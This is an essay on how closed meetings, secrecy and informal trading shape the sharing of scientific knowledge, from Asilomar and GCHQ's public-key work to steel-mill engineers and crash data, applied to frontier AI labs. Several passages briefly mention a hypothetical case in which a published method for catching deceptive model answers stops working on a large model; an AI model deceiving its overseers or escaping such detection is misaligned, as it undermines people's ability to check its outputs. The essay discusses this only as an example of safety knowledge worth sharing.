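Chatham House can discipline members who break its rule. Many other organisations that use the rule cannot, and depend on participants feeling morally bound by it. A breach may also be hard to trace, since anyone in the room could have given a journalist a speaker's name.

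### What a participant may do afterwards

Suppose a researcher from a frontier lab tells a closed meeting of forty people that a published method for catching deceptive answers stopped working on her company's largest model. A university researcher in the audience was about to spend three months on that method. The meeting's confidentiality rule determines what the university researcher may do next.

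| Action | Gordon rule | Chatham House Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel her own experiment | Yes | Yes |
| Tell a student what she heard | Only if the speaker agrees | Yes, without identifying the speaker |
| Publish the finding | Only with the speaker's written approval | Yes, without identifying the speaker |
| Name the speaker or the company | Only with the speaker's written approval | No |
| Name the meeting | The organisers ask authors not to | Yes, under the current wording |

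*Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* (Peterson, 2010) describes the Gordon rule more strictly, as a ban on using any information without permission. But nobody could enforce that ban against a researcher who hears that an experiment failed and quietly cancels her own, so she saves three months under either rule. A researcher elsewhere who had planned the same experiment can learn of the failure only if the speaker consents or the meeting used the Chatham House Rule.

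Even then, the warning may be vague. If only one company has a model that large, mentioning its size would reveal where the speaker works, and the guidance forbids identifying anyone implicitly. The university researcher would have to leave out the size, so readers would not know whether the failure applied to the models they use.

### Who gets in

Scientists apply to attend a Gordon conference, and its chair chooses among them. Attendees at each meeting elect the vice-chair of the next, who chairs the one after that, so they choose who will later select applicants. Applicants need at least a bachelor's degree or its equivalent, and those accepted pay a registration fee. For a conference on iron-sulphur enzymes, Gordon Research Conferences told applicants that their poster abstracts would be considered in selecting attendees. This lets applicants the chair doesn't know show that their work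 is good, which they could not do if the chair relied on personal recommendations.

Gordon raised $1,000 from each of 33 companies. Frontiers of Science reports that for many years these and later sponsors had guaranteed places for qualified scientists from their research divisions. Industrial scientists dominated the conferences in the 1940s and 1950s. In 1950 the committee in charge set up a fund to help scientists from universities and government attend. By 1969 universities and industry sent equal numbers, and by the mid-2000s about 81 per cent of participants were academics and just over 10 per cent came from industry. The fund probably helped, but academic attendance began to rise sharply only in the late 1950s, when federal money for university research was also growing quickly.

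Gibson Island had room for only 60 people at a conference. In the 1950s and 1960s the board considered 100 ideal, which is about the size of Price's invisible colleges. Conferences averaged 114 participants in 2005, and Gordon Research Conferences now limits them to 200. The share of participants from outside the United States rose from almost 14 per cent in 1971 to more than 34 per cent in 2005. Women made up less than 5 per cent of participants until 1970 and 29 per cent in 2005. These figures do not include the people whom chairs turned down, so readers cannot tell from them whether a chair favoured acquaintances over equally good strangers.

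The Chatham House Rule governs only what people do after a meeting, and the host decides whom to invite. Chatham House reserves the right in its *Code of conduct* to choose who attends its own events.

### From a private warning to Asilomar

In June 1973 a Gordon conference in New Hampshire led to a public warning. Herbert Boyer, a biochemist in San Francisco, had been working with Stanley Cohen of Stanford on a way to make recombinant DNA, which joins DNA from different organisms. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) cites a journalist's account that Cohen had made Boyer promise not to discuss the work at the conference. Boyer described it anyway, according to Maxine Singer, one of the two chairs. Somebody in the audience remarked that scientists could now combine any DNA they liked.

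Two researchers from Cambridge, England, asked the chairs, Singer and Dieter Söll, for time to discuss the dangers, and got half an hour on the last morning. Those still there agreed to write to the US National Academy of Sciences, and a slim majority wanted to publicise the letter. Because many people had already left, Singer and Söll sent a draft to all the participants and asked whether to publish it. A slim majority again said yes, and *Science* printed the letter that September. The letter referred openly to reports at the Gordon conference, although the organisation normally discourages such references.

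The academy turned to Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford. In July 1974 he and a small group of colleagues called for a voluntary halt to the experiments they considered most dangerous, and researchers everywhere complied. The group also proposed an international meeting to decide what should happen next. The meeting opened in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast.

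Nobody could apply to attend. Berg collected suggestions from the organisers and the heads of three working groups, circulated a list of about 150 scientists among them, and decided the final version himself. Peterson counts 153 participants: 83 molecular biologists from the United States, 50 from other countries, 16 journalists and four lawyers.

The journalists at Asilomar agreed to file nothing until the conference ended. The organisers taped the sessions for an archive and let any speaker ask them to stop the tape, but nobody did. Reporters could make their own recordings for their stories but not broadcast them. According to *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), Berg later said that having so many journalists there kept the conference from looking like "a secretive meeting of scientists".

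The participants recommended that research resume under strict safety rules. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, their advice went to an NIH committee, which issued guidelines in 1976. The organisers had planned to present the recommendations as their own, without a vote, but the participants insisted on voting and approved them overwhelmingly. The organisers then edited the text further, which annoyed some who had voted for it.

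Participants at Asilomar may have been less candid than the tapes suggest. Henry Bourne, who wrote a history of the research, drew on Cohen's and Boyer's accounts to argue that the atmosphere made scientists afraid to speak or vote as they believed. Cohen himself voted against the recommendations, as did James Watson and Joshua Lederberg. Scientists with less secure reputations might have been too afraid to do the same, but this cannot be determined from a show of hands.

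### Who was missing

The Asilomar organisers invited Jonathan Beckwith, a Harvard microbiologist who belonged to Science for the People, a group of politically radical scientists. He could not come and suggested a postdoctoral researcher from the group, but the organisers declined because they wanted senior people. Another member, Jonathan King of MIT, said he never received an invitation, although Berg and his fellow organiser David Baltimore thought he had. King regarded the idea of one left-wing scientist among 150 people as "a set-up". The group sent an *Open Letter to the Asilomar Conference on Hazards of Recombinant DNA* instead. Sydney Brenner, another organiser, said most people read it and threw it away.

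Cobb (2025), in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, notes that Matthew Meselson was also absent. Meselson had isolated the first restriction enzyme, the kind of tool that made the new experiments possible, and had helped persuade President Nixon to abandon biological weapons, but Cobb found no sign in the archives that anyone had considered inviting him. At the opening session, Baltimore ruled out any discussion of biological weapons, even though he called the technology possibly the most potent one for making them. One working group wanted the final statement to call for a treaty against military use, but the organisers left this out.

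Meselson might not have changed that decision, since a member of the working group was a campaigner against biological weapons. The absence of Science for the People probably mattered more, because participants discussed how the research should proceed and hardly considered whether it should. That dispute soon moved to Cambridge, Massachusetts, where in 1976 disagreements among molecular biologists around Boston led the city council to consider its own rules, as *Asilomar Goes Underground* recounts.

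The organisers of a fiftieth-anniversary meeting in 2025 deliberately invited a wider range of people. According to Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*, the more than 300 attendees included undergraduates, social scientists, artists and 60 younger leaders.

### Candour and checking

Critics can argue about who was missing from Asilomar because they know who attended, and they can consult tapes of the meeting. The historian Susan Wright used the tapes to show that some participants repeatedly tried to add a statement that certain experiments should never take place, and that Berg and Baltimore resisted. The Gordon conference of 1973 left no such record. Accounts of what Boyer disclosed there rely on memory, and even the famous remark that followed his talk survives in two wordings. SNAC's *Gordon Research Conferences*, a catalogue entry for the organisation's archive, describes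 the collection as "thin" on science because everything was off the record.

Much of the evidence that closed meetings make people more candid comes from the organisations that run them. Resources for the Future, an American research institute, recommends the Chatham House Rule to obtain more candid information. The claim is plausible, since Boyer might well have kept his promise to Cohen if reporters had been present. But nobody knows what he would have said, and the speakers at Asilomar agreed to be taped, though they could have refused.

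In AI safety, the usefulness of an off-the-record claim depends largely on whether outsiders can test it. If an anonymous lab researcher reports that a published method fails, outsiders can treat this as a tip and try the method on any large model they can get. They can do little with an anonymous assurance that a company's unreleased model is safe, because only the company can test it. They also cannot ask an anonymous speaker for data, and if two participants write about the same remark separately, readers may mistake it for two independent reports. Participants can question the speaker, but if the list of participants is secret, nobody else can tell whether they included a well-informed critic.

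The choice of participants matters even more because scientists tend to trust their own work. In a study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation in California, Grace examined Asilomar as a possible model for the field. She reports that Berg, Watson and Singer all noticed colleagues who thought other people's experiments might be dangerous but considered their own safe. A meeting made up mostly of frontier lab staff could have the same weakness, and outsiders could not detect it from an unsigned summary.

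The Gordon rule suits scientists who intend to publish, because it protects their claim to credit until they do. But it can keep a frontier lab's unpublished findings from outsiders indefinitely. The Chatham House Rule lets attendees share such findings, but the speaker still owes her employer confidentiality, and colleagues in the audience will know who spoke.

Organisers could instead follow Singer and Söll, who asked everyone at a private meeting to approve one specific public statement. This requires no recording and lets participants keep the rest of the discussion private. It also gives those who would rather say nothing publicly a chance to block the statement, as they nearly did in 1973.

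## Secret and open cryptography as two communities working side by side

In 1940 American physicists went further than an off-the-record rule and agreed to withhold finished papers on uranium. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian-born physicist in New York, had been asking colleagues since early 1939 not to publish results that might help Germany build a bomb, but a group in Paris refused. In June 1940 Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson (later the editor of *Science* who attacked the NIH groups) announced element 93 in *The Physical Review*, and British physicists protested. That summer Gregory Breit, of the University of Wisconsin, got editors to send papers on fission to a committee that decided which ones should wait. Compliance was voluntary. Louis Turner of Princeton had submitted a paper in May on getting atomic energy from the common form of uranium, and it did not appear until 1946. But in 1942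 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped printing work on fission, concluded that the United States was probably building a bomb, and warned Stalin.

In cryptography, the study of how to protect messages with codes, government researchers have long worked in secret while researchers at universities and companies published. The two groups sometimes solved the same problem. Where the secret work later became public, we can compare the dates to see how far ahead the government researchers were.

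### Two discoveries of public-key cryptography

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. James Ellis, who worked at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, recalled in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that supplying keys to every unit was difficult for the armed forces. Like everyone else, he assumed that shared keys were unavoidable, because a recipient who knew no more than an eavesdropper could understand no more. Then he read a wartime Bell Telephone report in which the recipient of a call added noise to the line and subtracted it afterwards. An eavesdropper heard only the noise, and the caller needed no key because the recipient was helping to hide the message. One night in bed, Ellis wondered whether coded text could work the same way, and he proved in a few minutes that it could in principle.

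Singh's *Unsung Heroes of Cryptography* compares public-key cryptography to a padlock. Bob leaves open padlocks at post offices around the world, so Alice, or anyone else, can put a message for him in a box and snap one shut. Only Bob can open the box, because he has the only key and never sends it to anyone.

Ellis's proof used tables too large for anyone to build, and he left the practical version to colleagues who knew more number theory. In November 1973 Cocks supplied one in *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'*. It was essentially the method now called RSA, after Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, who found it independently at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). With tiny numbers, RSA works like this:

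1. Bob picks two prime numbers, 3 and 11, and multiplies them to get 33.
2. He also picks the number 3 as an exponent. He publishes 33 and the exponent, which together are his padlock.
3. He subtracts 1 from each prime and multiplies the results, which gives 2 × 10 = 20. He then looks for a number that leaves a remainder of 1 when he multiplies it by the exponent and divides by 20. That number is 7, since 3 × 7 = 21. He keeps it secret, as his key.
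4. Alice wants to send the number 4. She works out 4³ = 64, divides by 33 and sends Bob the remainder, 31.
5. Bob works out 31⁷ = 27,512,614,111 and divides by 33. The remainder is 4.

An eavesdropper who wants Bob's key has to split 33 into its two primes. That is easy, but real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, and nobody has published a practical way to split those on an ordinary computer. In Cocks's version the exponent is always the published number, so Alice would raise 4 to the 33rd power, which in this example happens to leave a remainder of 31 again. Ellis considered the differences between the two methods superficial.

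Outside government, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman arrived at Ellis's idea at Stanford in the mid-1970s. Colleagues had warned Hellman that he would only rediscover what the US National Security Agency (NSA), GCHQ's American counterpart, already knew. Ralph Merkle, a student at Berkeley, had proposed something similar for a course project in 1974, but his instructor was not interested. Merkle submitted a paper to a journal in 1975, and it did not appear until 1978, so the open community could also delay a newcomer's work.

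| Idea | Secret paper | Open paper | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can exchange secret messages without first sharing a key | Ellis, January 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, June 1976 | 6 years 5 months |
| RSA | Cocks, November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, April 1977 | 3 years 5 months |
| A way for two people to agree on a key while others listen | Williamson, August 1976 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | 3 months |
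| Encryption based on the "knapsack" problem | None | Merkle and Hellman, October 1977 | Outsiders were first |

The three months in the third row are only the gap between two papers. According to Ellis, his colleague Malcolm Williamson had thought of the method long before he wrote it up.

GCHQ itself said nothing until December 1997, when Ellis's history appeared on a government website. Blaze (1997), in *secret history of the development of PK crypto*, told other cryptographers on a mailing list that Ellis's history was the most interesting paper he had seen in a while. Anyone relying on GCHQ to publish would have waited 24 years for Cocks's method and almost 28 for Ellis's idea. Diffie accepted that GCHQ had invented both in parallel, according to *Going to War over Prime Numbers*.

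These lags may understate how long a secret community can stay ahead. Agencies rarely admit to a discovery before outsiders have made it too, so the table would leave out any discovery that outsiders never made.

### What GCHQ gained from its lead

GCHQ seems to have gained very little. Cocks says in Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks* that the agency thought hard about using his method and decided, correctly at the time, that it was too expensive. In August 1976 Williamson estimated in *Thoughts on Cheaper Non-Secret Encryption* that a minicomputer would need about five minutes to produce 1,600 bits of key. Ellis refused to discuss particular applications, so GCHQ may have found uses it has never revealed. But Schneier points out in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* (1998) that the first military device to use public-key cryptography, a secure telephone called the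 STU-III, dates from the 1980s, long after academics had explained the technology.

Secrecy also left Williamson with few people who could check his work. He admitted in the same note that he had come to "doubt the whole theory", because he could not prove his method was secure. One refinement looked too good to be true, and he asked anyone who could find the flaw to tell him. He thought published research on the difficulty of computations might help, but regretted that he lacked the background to understand one of the papers he needed.

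Nobody has proved RSA secure. In his 1974 report, *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field*, Williamson had already accepted that any such system depends on nobody discovering a good way to solve the eavesdropper's problem. The best available reassurance is that many capable people have tried to find one and failed. GCHQ could not put many people on the problem, but the open research community could. Open researchers spent decades testing RSA, and in 1982 Shamir broke the basic knapsack scheme, so everybody knew not to use it. Price thought a company or nation gives up this help with validation when it keeps a finding to itself.

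Schneier argues that GCHQ never understood what it had. Soldiers deal with people in their own chain of command, so in his view it didn't occur to GCHQ's researchers that strangers might want to exchange messages securely, or might need digital signatures to check who had sent them. He is persuasive about signatures, which Diffie and Hellman proposed in 1976. He goes too far when he says that the British did not see their idea as a solution to key management, since Ellis had started from that problem. But Ellis conceded Schneier's larger point when he met Diffie in 1982. According to The Irish Times' *Crypto Wars*, he told Diffie "you did more with it than we did" but otherwise kept the secret.

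Ellis defended secrecy in cryptography. Most scientists want to publish first, he wrote, but cryptography is most valuable when possible adversaries know as little as possible. Cryptographers therefore work in closed communities, large enough for colleagues to check one another and small enough to keep outsiders ignorant. He thought an agency should release its secrets only once it clearly had nothing more to gain from keeping them. GCHQ waited longer than that, and Gutmann (1997), in *UK spooks invent RSA*, quotes an admission in an introduction to Ellis's history that there had been "no urgency" to publish it for 11 years. GCHQ finally acted because Cocks was about to present new work at a conference. Ellis died before the history came out, so he never received public credit for an idea he had had nearly thirty years earlier.

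### The DES design secret

IBM and the NSA had a different secret that outsiders took much longer to rediscover, and they probably got more out of it. In the early 1970s the US National Bureau of Standards asked for a cipher that businesses could use to protect their data. IBM submitted one, the NSA examined it, and in 1977 it became the Data Encryption Standard (DES). Neither IBM nor the NSA fully explained how the designers had chosen certain tables in the cipher, and many outsiders suspected the NSA had planted a weakness there. In 1978 a US Senate committee reported that the NSA had persuaded IBM to accept a shorter key and had indirectly helped with the tables, but had not tampered with the design.

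Around 1990 Shamir and Eli Biham, working in Israel, published differential cryptanalysis, a general technique for testing the strength of ciphers like DES. They found that DES resisted it surprisingly well and that small changes to its tables would have made the cipher much weaker. Some other ciphers did badly, including FEAL, which a Japanese telephone company had introduced in 1987.

Don Coppersmith, who had helped to design DES, explained in the *IBM Journal of Research and Development* in 1994 that IBM's team had known of differential cryptanalysis by 1974 and had chosen the cipher's tables to withstand it. After talks with the NSA, IBM kept its reasons secret because publishing them would have revealed a technique that worked against many ciphers and reduced an American advantage over other countries. Outsiders were about 16 years behind IBM, which took 20 years to confirm that it had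 known of the technique. The NSA's lead may have been longer.

People who used DES benefited from the secret without knowing it, but those who designed or relied on other ciphers did not. For 16 years the NSA may have been able to read some of the messages sent with those other ciphers. How much it read is still secret, so outsiders can't estimate how much this mattered.

The main harm was distrust. Critics of DES had claimed that its tables hid a weakness and that its key was too short. They were wrong about the tables, which were stronger than they could have known, but right about the key. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that recovered a DES key in under three days. In 1977 an outsider who read the official assurances had no good way to tell which accusation was right.

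### Who decides what cryptographers may publish

By 1977 the open community was producing work that the NSA would have preferred to keep quiet. That July an NSA employee named Joseph Meyer, writing as a private citizen, warned the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers that its members might break arms export law, which covered technical information about ciphers, if they presented cryptography at international meetings. Hellman's group was due to speak at one of these meetings at Cornell in October. On the advice of Stanford's lawyer, Hellman presented his students' papers himself, because the university could defend a professor more easily than a student. One of the papers described the knapsack scheme, which GCHQ had not thought of. At MIT, Rivest delayed mailing the thousands of requested copies of the RSA paper while lawyers considered the risk, but the government prosecuted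 nobody.

Admiral Bobby Inman, who became director of the NSA that summer, said that Meyer had acted on his own, but he shared the concern. In a speech in January 1979, he argued that open research could make it harder for the agency to read foreign messages and protect American ones. He suggested that Congress might have to restrict what researchers could publish, and he asked them to talk to him.

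The American Council on Education, which represents universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980 to look for a compromise. Its members included Hellman, the NSA's general counsel and George Davida, a computer scientist in Milwaukee. In 1978 the government had put a secrecy order on an invention of Davida's, then withdrawn it after protests. In February 1981 the group recommended voluntary prepublication review. The NSA would invite authors to submit manuscripts and would explain any changes it wanted. A committee of five would advise on disputes, but authors would still decide what to publish.

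Davida dissented. He argued that restraints would damage research in computing and mathematics as well as cryptography, and that businesses and private citizens needed good ciphers because computers held more and more of their records. He thought the NSA could do its job by staying ahead of everybody else. The other members could reply that their scheme took only some of an author's time and might head off a much more burdensome law. Inman, by then deputy director of the CIA, made that threat openly in January 1982, when he told a meeting of scientists that if they refused voluntary review, public anger would eventually lead to compulsory limits.

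Congress passed no such law, and many cryptographers never sent the NSA anything. In 1989 the agency asked Xerox to restrict the circulation of a paper on fast and inexpensive encryption by Merkle, one of the company's computer scientists. John Gilmore, a computer consultant who strongly opposed the request, got a copy and sent it to more than 8,000 sites on a computer network, as Markoff (1989) reported in *Paper on Codes Is Sent Despite U.S. Objections*. Gilmore had not agreed to voluntary review, which restrains only the people who accept it.

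### The findings of December 2026

In December 2026, the frontier labs Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The researchers had made the discoveries in recent months while testing unreleased models. The companies told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They are withholding the names of the affected algorithms, their methods and the exact dates. They said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers. Both companies now plan to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than previously planned.

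Three days earlier, the NSA (2026) had told operators of national security systems to speed up the same move. It described the discoveries, together with existing worries about quantum computers, as a significant threat. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the government and the labs had been discussing the matter privately since the summer.

Few outsiders can have known about this at the time. On 28 November, Cook (2026) mentioned in *Cryptography in the Age of AI* speculation that the labs were withholding results too dangerous to publish, and gave a reason to suspect that they were not. In 1942 Flerov had correctly inferred that American fission research was secret because papers on the subject had suddenly disappeared from American journals, but the labs were still publishing cryptography. On 30 November Anthropic released findings about a different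 family of ciphers, so a reader could easily have assumed that it was publishing everything.

This disclosure is more useful to outsiders than IBM's silence about DES, because a bank can switch to the new standards without knowing what is wrong with the old ones. But the bank cannot check the assurance that there is no immediate threat, and if it has hundreds of old systems, it has only general guidance on which to replace first. Without the dates of discovery, nobody will be able to tell how far outsiders were behind the labs.

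The NSA has reportedly also tried to slow the research. Two unnamed sources told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused AI-powered cryptography research at the agency's request, Anthropic since October and Google since November (*US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, Reuters via Geo News, 2026). VandeHei also reports the request but says it is unclear whether every company complied, and the joint statement does not mention a pause. According to the Reuters sources, the agency is considering requiring that it see significant code-breaking results first and that people doing sensitive work hold US security clearances. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said the government was right to make such decisions about encryption.

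In 1981 the NSA asked only to see finished papers. Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer and Turing Award winner, objects to going further. She argues that laboratories should be careful about how they disclose dangerous discoveries, and she welcomes closer coordination with security agencies (Goldwasser 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). But she opposes slowing research, because people come to trust ciphers that survive attempts to break them and nobody can assume mathematics will stay inside one country or a few companies. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in public confidence in cryptography.

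The history mostly supports her. Diffie and Hellman did their work without a leak from GCHQ, and IBM's team discovered on its own what the NSA wanted kept secret. Two labs have now separately found weaknesses within a few months, although they did not say in their statement whether they found the same ones. The strongest counterexample is differential cryptanalysis, which stayed out of the open literature for 16 years. But few people outside government were studying ciphers for much of that time, and a lead that long is much less likely now that several companies have models that can do this work.

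One of the Reuters sources said that the pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. Nobody has shown that this figure applies to cryptography, but if it did, the pause would have used up about two-thirds of the lead. VandeHei reports that some officials fear China could steal the labs' work, which gives them an argument for the pause, because China can't steal results the labs haven't produced yet.

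The proposed clearances would also exclude people by nationality. AI companies employ foreign experts around the world, and would have to seek exemptions for them or reserve key research for American staff. Williamson was isolated but could still read his own reports, whereas one of the Reuters sources said that some non-American cryptographers might have their own work classified and lose the right to see it.

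## Studies of company research and what rivals share

GCHQ's mathematicians told outsiders almost nothing about public-key cryptography for more than twenty years. Engineers in ordinary companies also have secrets, but many routinely help people at competing companies. Researchers have studied how outside knowledge enters these companies and which secrets engineers will share.

### The few people who bring knowledge in

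Thomas Allen of MIT spent over a decade studying who talked to whom in the laboratories of large American companies. Most engineers had little direct contact with outside sources. A few people read widely, kept up acquaintances elsewhere and told their colleagues what they learned. Allen called them gatekeepers in *Managing the Flow of Technology* (Allen, 1984). According to MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides that summarise some of his comparisons, the people who talked most with their colleagues read significantly more refereed journals than other staff in nine of ten laboratories. They also had more regular outside contacts in all seven laboratories compared on this.

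A journal article or conference remark rarely fits a company's specific problem, so gatekeepers also restated it in the company's own terms. Allen thought this was their main contribution. Gatekeepers were usually strong engineers in junior supervisory posts, with at least five years in the organisation. Managers who tried to appoint gatekeepers failed, mainly because the people they chose lacked the necessary social skills.

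Katz and Tushman (1979), in *External Communication and Project Performance*, tested whether gatekeepers improved results. They asked 345 professionals at one company's laboratory to list their work conversations on one day a week for fifteen weeks, then compared performance ratings for about 60 projects, 20 of which had a gatekeeper. Projects with gatekeepers had better ratings when the work was defined by the company's own products and methods, but worse ratings when it was basic research. They argued that scientists already share a language with outside colleagues and do better talking to them directly.

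The internet has made outside information much easier to find, but few people seem to use it to keep up with their field. Whelan, Teigland and colleagues mapped communication in an Irish group that designed medical devices in *How Internet technologies impact information flows in R&D* (2008). They defined a gatekeeper as someone in the top fifth for both internal and outside communication. Allen had found that nearly 20 per cent of staff met a similar test, so the two top fifths were almost the same people. In the Irish group only four of 70 met it, when chance alone would produce about three. One set of specialists found information, mostly online, and passed it to well-connected colleagues who knew who could use it. This is one group in one company, but it suggests that an outsider's warning may now have to pass through two people before it reaches an engineer who can act on it.

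### Steel engineers who helped their competitors

Eric von Hippel, also at MIT, studied what engineers shared with rival firms. For *Cooperation Between Rivals* (von Hippel, 1988), he interviewed managers at eleven American steel minimills, which melt scrap in electric furnaces instead of making steel from ore. He chose the four largest firms, six others at random, and Quanex, a Houston firm that several interviewees had described as an exception.

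All the firms except Quanex said they traded know-how, sometimes with direct competitors. An engineer with a problem would telephone someone he had met at a conference. Some firms trained a competitor's workers without charge or sent their own staff to help set up unfamiliar equipment. The firms kept no accounts of these favours but expected them to be returned. Bayou Steel said that how much it revealed depended on "what the other guy knows". Chaparral, one of the two firms with major development programmes, allowed plant visits only from those who would allow visits in return.

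Engineers refused to share information they thought was vital to their own firm. One generally open company kept a rolling technique to itself for several years and earned an extra $140 a ton from a shape that no other minimill could make. Ordinary wire rod cost minimills about $284 a ton to produce in 1981. The company lost this advantage when its production staff explained the technique to a competitor at a trade association meeting, which infuriated the sales department. Quanex said it had nothing to learn from the minimills and that its real competitors were specialty steel makers, who normally kept secrets.

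In pilot interviews in other industries, trading seemed common in aerospace and among makers of waferboard, a wood panel, but rare or absent among powdered-metal firms and producers of a particular biological enzyme.

Unlike publication, trading gives information only to those who trade. The economist Robert C. Allen found that English ironmasters published the heights and temperatures of their improved furnaces between 1850 and 1875, apparently giving valuable designs to everyone. Von Hippel suspected that they traded the best information privately and published it only after it lost its value. If he was right, the published record makes that industry look more open than it was.

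### When sharing pays

Von Hippel explained both the trading and the refusals with a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two firms each have a piece of know-how that the other lacks. Each piece is worth R to a firm that has it, plus ΔR if the rival lacks it. In the invented figures below, R is 10 in both cases, while ΔR is 2 for a minor furnace repair and 15 for a technique that wins customers.

| What the firms do | Furnace repair | Technique that wins customers |
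|---|---|---|
| Both share | 20 each | 20 each |
| Neither shares | 12 each | 25 each |
| Only one shares | 10 for the sharer, 22 for the other | 10 for the sharer, 35 for the other |

In this model, trading is profitable only when R is greater than ΔR. Both firms gain by sharing what they know about the furnace repairs, and the prospect of further trades can keep them from cheating, as in David's account of scientists. But they would do better to keep secret the techniques that win customers, even if they trusted each other completely.

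The same information can cross this line. Aerospace engineers told von Hippel and his students that they normally helped one another freely, but stopped when a major government contract was coming up and started again once someone had won it. Rivals could have worked out the same know-how themselves, but not before the deadline. Frontier labs release new models every few months, so their competition may never pause long enough to make trading safe.

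Schrader (1990), in *Informal Technology Transfer Between Firms*, tested the idea on more people. He sent questionnaires to 477 technical managers in the specialty steel and minimill industry and got 294 usable replies. Of those who replied, 83 per cent had given technical information to someone at another steel firm in the previous year. Schrader asked half the managers about the last request they had granted and the other half about the last they had refused. They were less likely to help a direct competitor, or to reveal something important to their own firm that the other person couldn't easily get elsewhere. Even so, about 29 per cent of the granted requests came from likely competitors.

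Friendship made no significant difference to whether a manager granted a request. That is some evidence against a clique, but it covers only people who asked, and several managers in Schrader's pilot interviews said that most of their trading partners were good acquaintances or friends. Managers were also more willing to help people who knew a lot, so a firm that was barely keeping up had trouble getting the information it needed to catch up, much as David's theory would predict for a beginner in science.

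Interviewees also described a rule against passing a firm's information to a third party. They could say which firm had the answer, but the third party had to ask that firm directly. The rule lets the firm decide who learns its secrets, as the Gordon rule does for a speaker's results.

Managers whose firms took part in trading rated their firms as more successful, but the correlation was only 0.19. Trading may have helped a little, or successful firms may have had more to offer.

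### University scientists who withheld results

Academic scientists withhold results too, even though they are supposed to publish. Blumenthal and colleagues (1997), in *Withholding Research Results in Academic Life Science*, surveyed scientists at the 50 American universities with the most NIH funding. Of the 2,167 who replied, 19.8 per cent had delayed publishing results by more than six months at least once in the previous three years, for example to apply for a patent or protect their lead. In answer to another question, 8.9 per cent said they had refused to share results with other university scientists. Those who were commercialising their research were more likely to have delayed publication and to have refused to share results.

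Some academics withheld data and materials even after publishing their work. Campbell and colleagues surveyed life scientists at 100 universities in 2000 and reported the results in *Data Withholding in Academic Genetics* (2002). Among geneticists who had asked other academics for data, materials or further information about published work, 47 per cent had been refused at least once in three years. Academics refused about 10 per cent of all such requests, and 28 per cent of geneticists said that refusals had prevented them from confirming published research. Those who admitted withholding most often cited the effort involved (80 per cent), but many wanted to protect a junior colleague's chance to publish (64 per cent) or their own (53 per cent).

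Campbell's survey did not repeat Blumenthal's questions on the same population, so the two sets of figures can't show a trend. But more geneticists thought that sharing had decreased over the previous decade (35 per cent) than thought it had increased (14 per cent).

### Why car companies keep crash data to themselves

Companies that develop self-driving cars could learn from one another's crashes and near-crashes, yet they rarely release more than regulators require. For *My Precious Crash Data*, Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues (2025) interviewed twelve people from twelve organisations during 2023 to find out why. All twelve saw benefits in sharing. One pointed out that cars from many companies were collecting the same data over and over in the San Francisco Bay Area.

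The interviewees worried more that crash data would reveal how their company designed its cars than that it would violate people's privacy, since most of them already blurred faces. A competitor might learn which events the company considered dangerous, how it had built its machine-learning system and where that system failed. The data could also raise awkward questions about who was legally responsible for a crash.

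Raw recordings become more valuable as people work on them. Someone has to find the few dangerous moments in a huge amount of recorded driving, decide what made them dangerous and label them. One engineer's team had learned to look for a person lying on the ground, which could mean a car had hit a cyclist or motorcyclist. Another interviewee's company had 600 to 700 people labelling data. After spending so much, the companies regarded the results as their own property, even though the interviewees agreed that road safety was a public good.

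Competition and the law strengthen that attitude. American law protects a trade secret if it is valuable because others don't know it and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Telling a competitor who hasn't promised to keep it secret usually ends the protection. The engineers von Hippel studied could use what they heard without fear of a lawsuit because most of it was protected only by secrecy and was worth too little to justify a contract. Once a company decides that its safety data is worth defending in court, it can no longer let each engineer decide what to tell rivals.

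### Which side of the line safety knowledge falls on

Von Hippel expected rivals to share information about safety hazards, such as the dangers of dioxin in the chemical industry. Schrader likewise classed help with safety and environmental rules as a topic of low competitive importance. He found managers more willing to share information on such topics, although the result was statistically significant only after he estimated some missing answers.

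The car companies treat safety knowledge differently because safety is a large part of what they sell. Fewer accidents at a steel mill don't necessarily mean better steel, but a car that recognises a fallen cyclist is a better product. Under von Hippel's distinction, knowledge about a hazard is therefore shareable when it helps everyone avoid the same harm without showing how one firm's product works.

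Frontier labs probably have some safety knowledge they could share at little risk and some that would help their competitors. A lab loses little by warning others that a published method for detecting deception has stopped working. It loses much more if the evidence reveals how it trains its models or exposes a fault to customers that a rival's model doesn't have. Sandhaus and colleagues suggest that car companies build a shared simulator of dangerous road situations, so that each could share what it has learned about hazards without revealing how its own cars handle them. Labs could similarly exchange descriptions of situations in which models misbehaved while keeping their training methods private.

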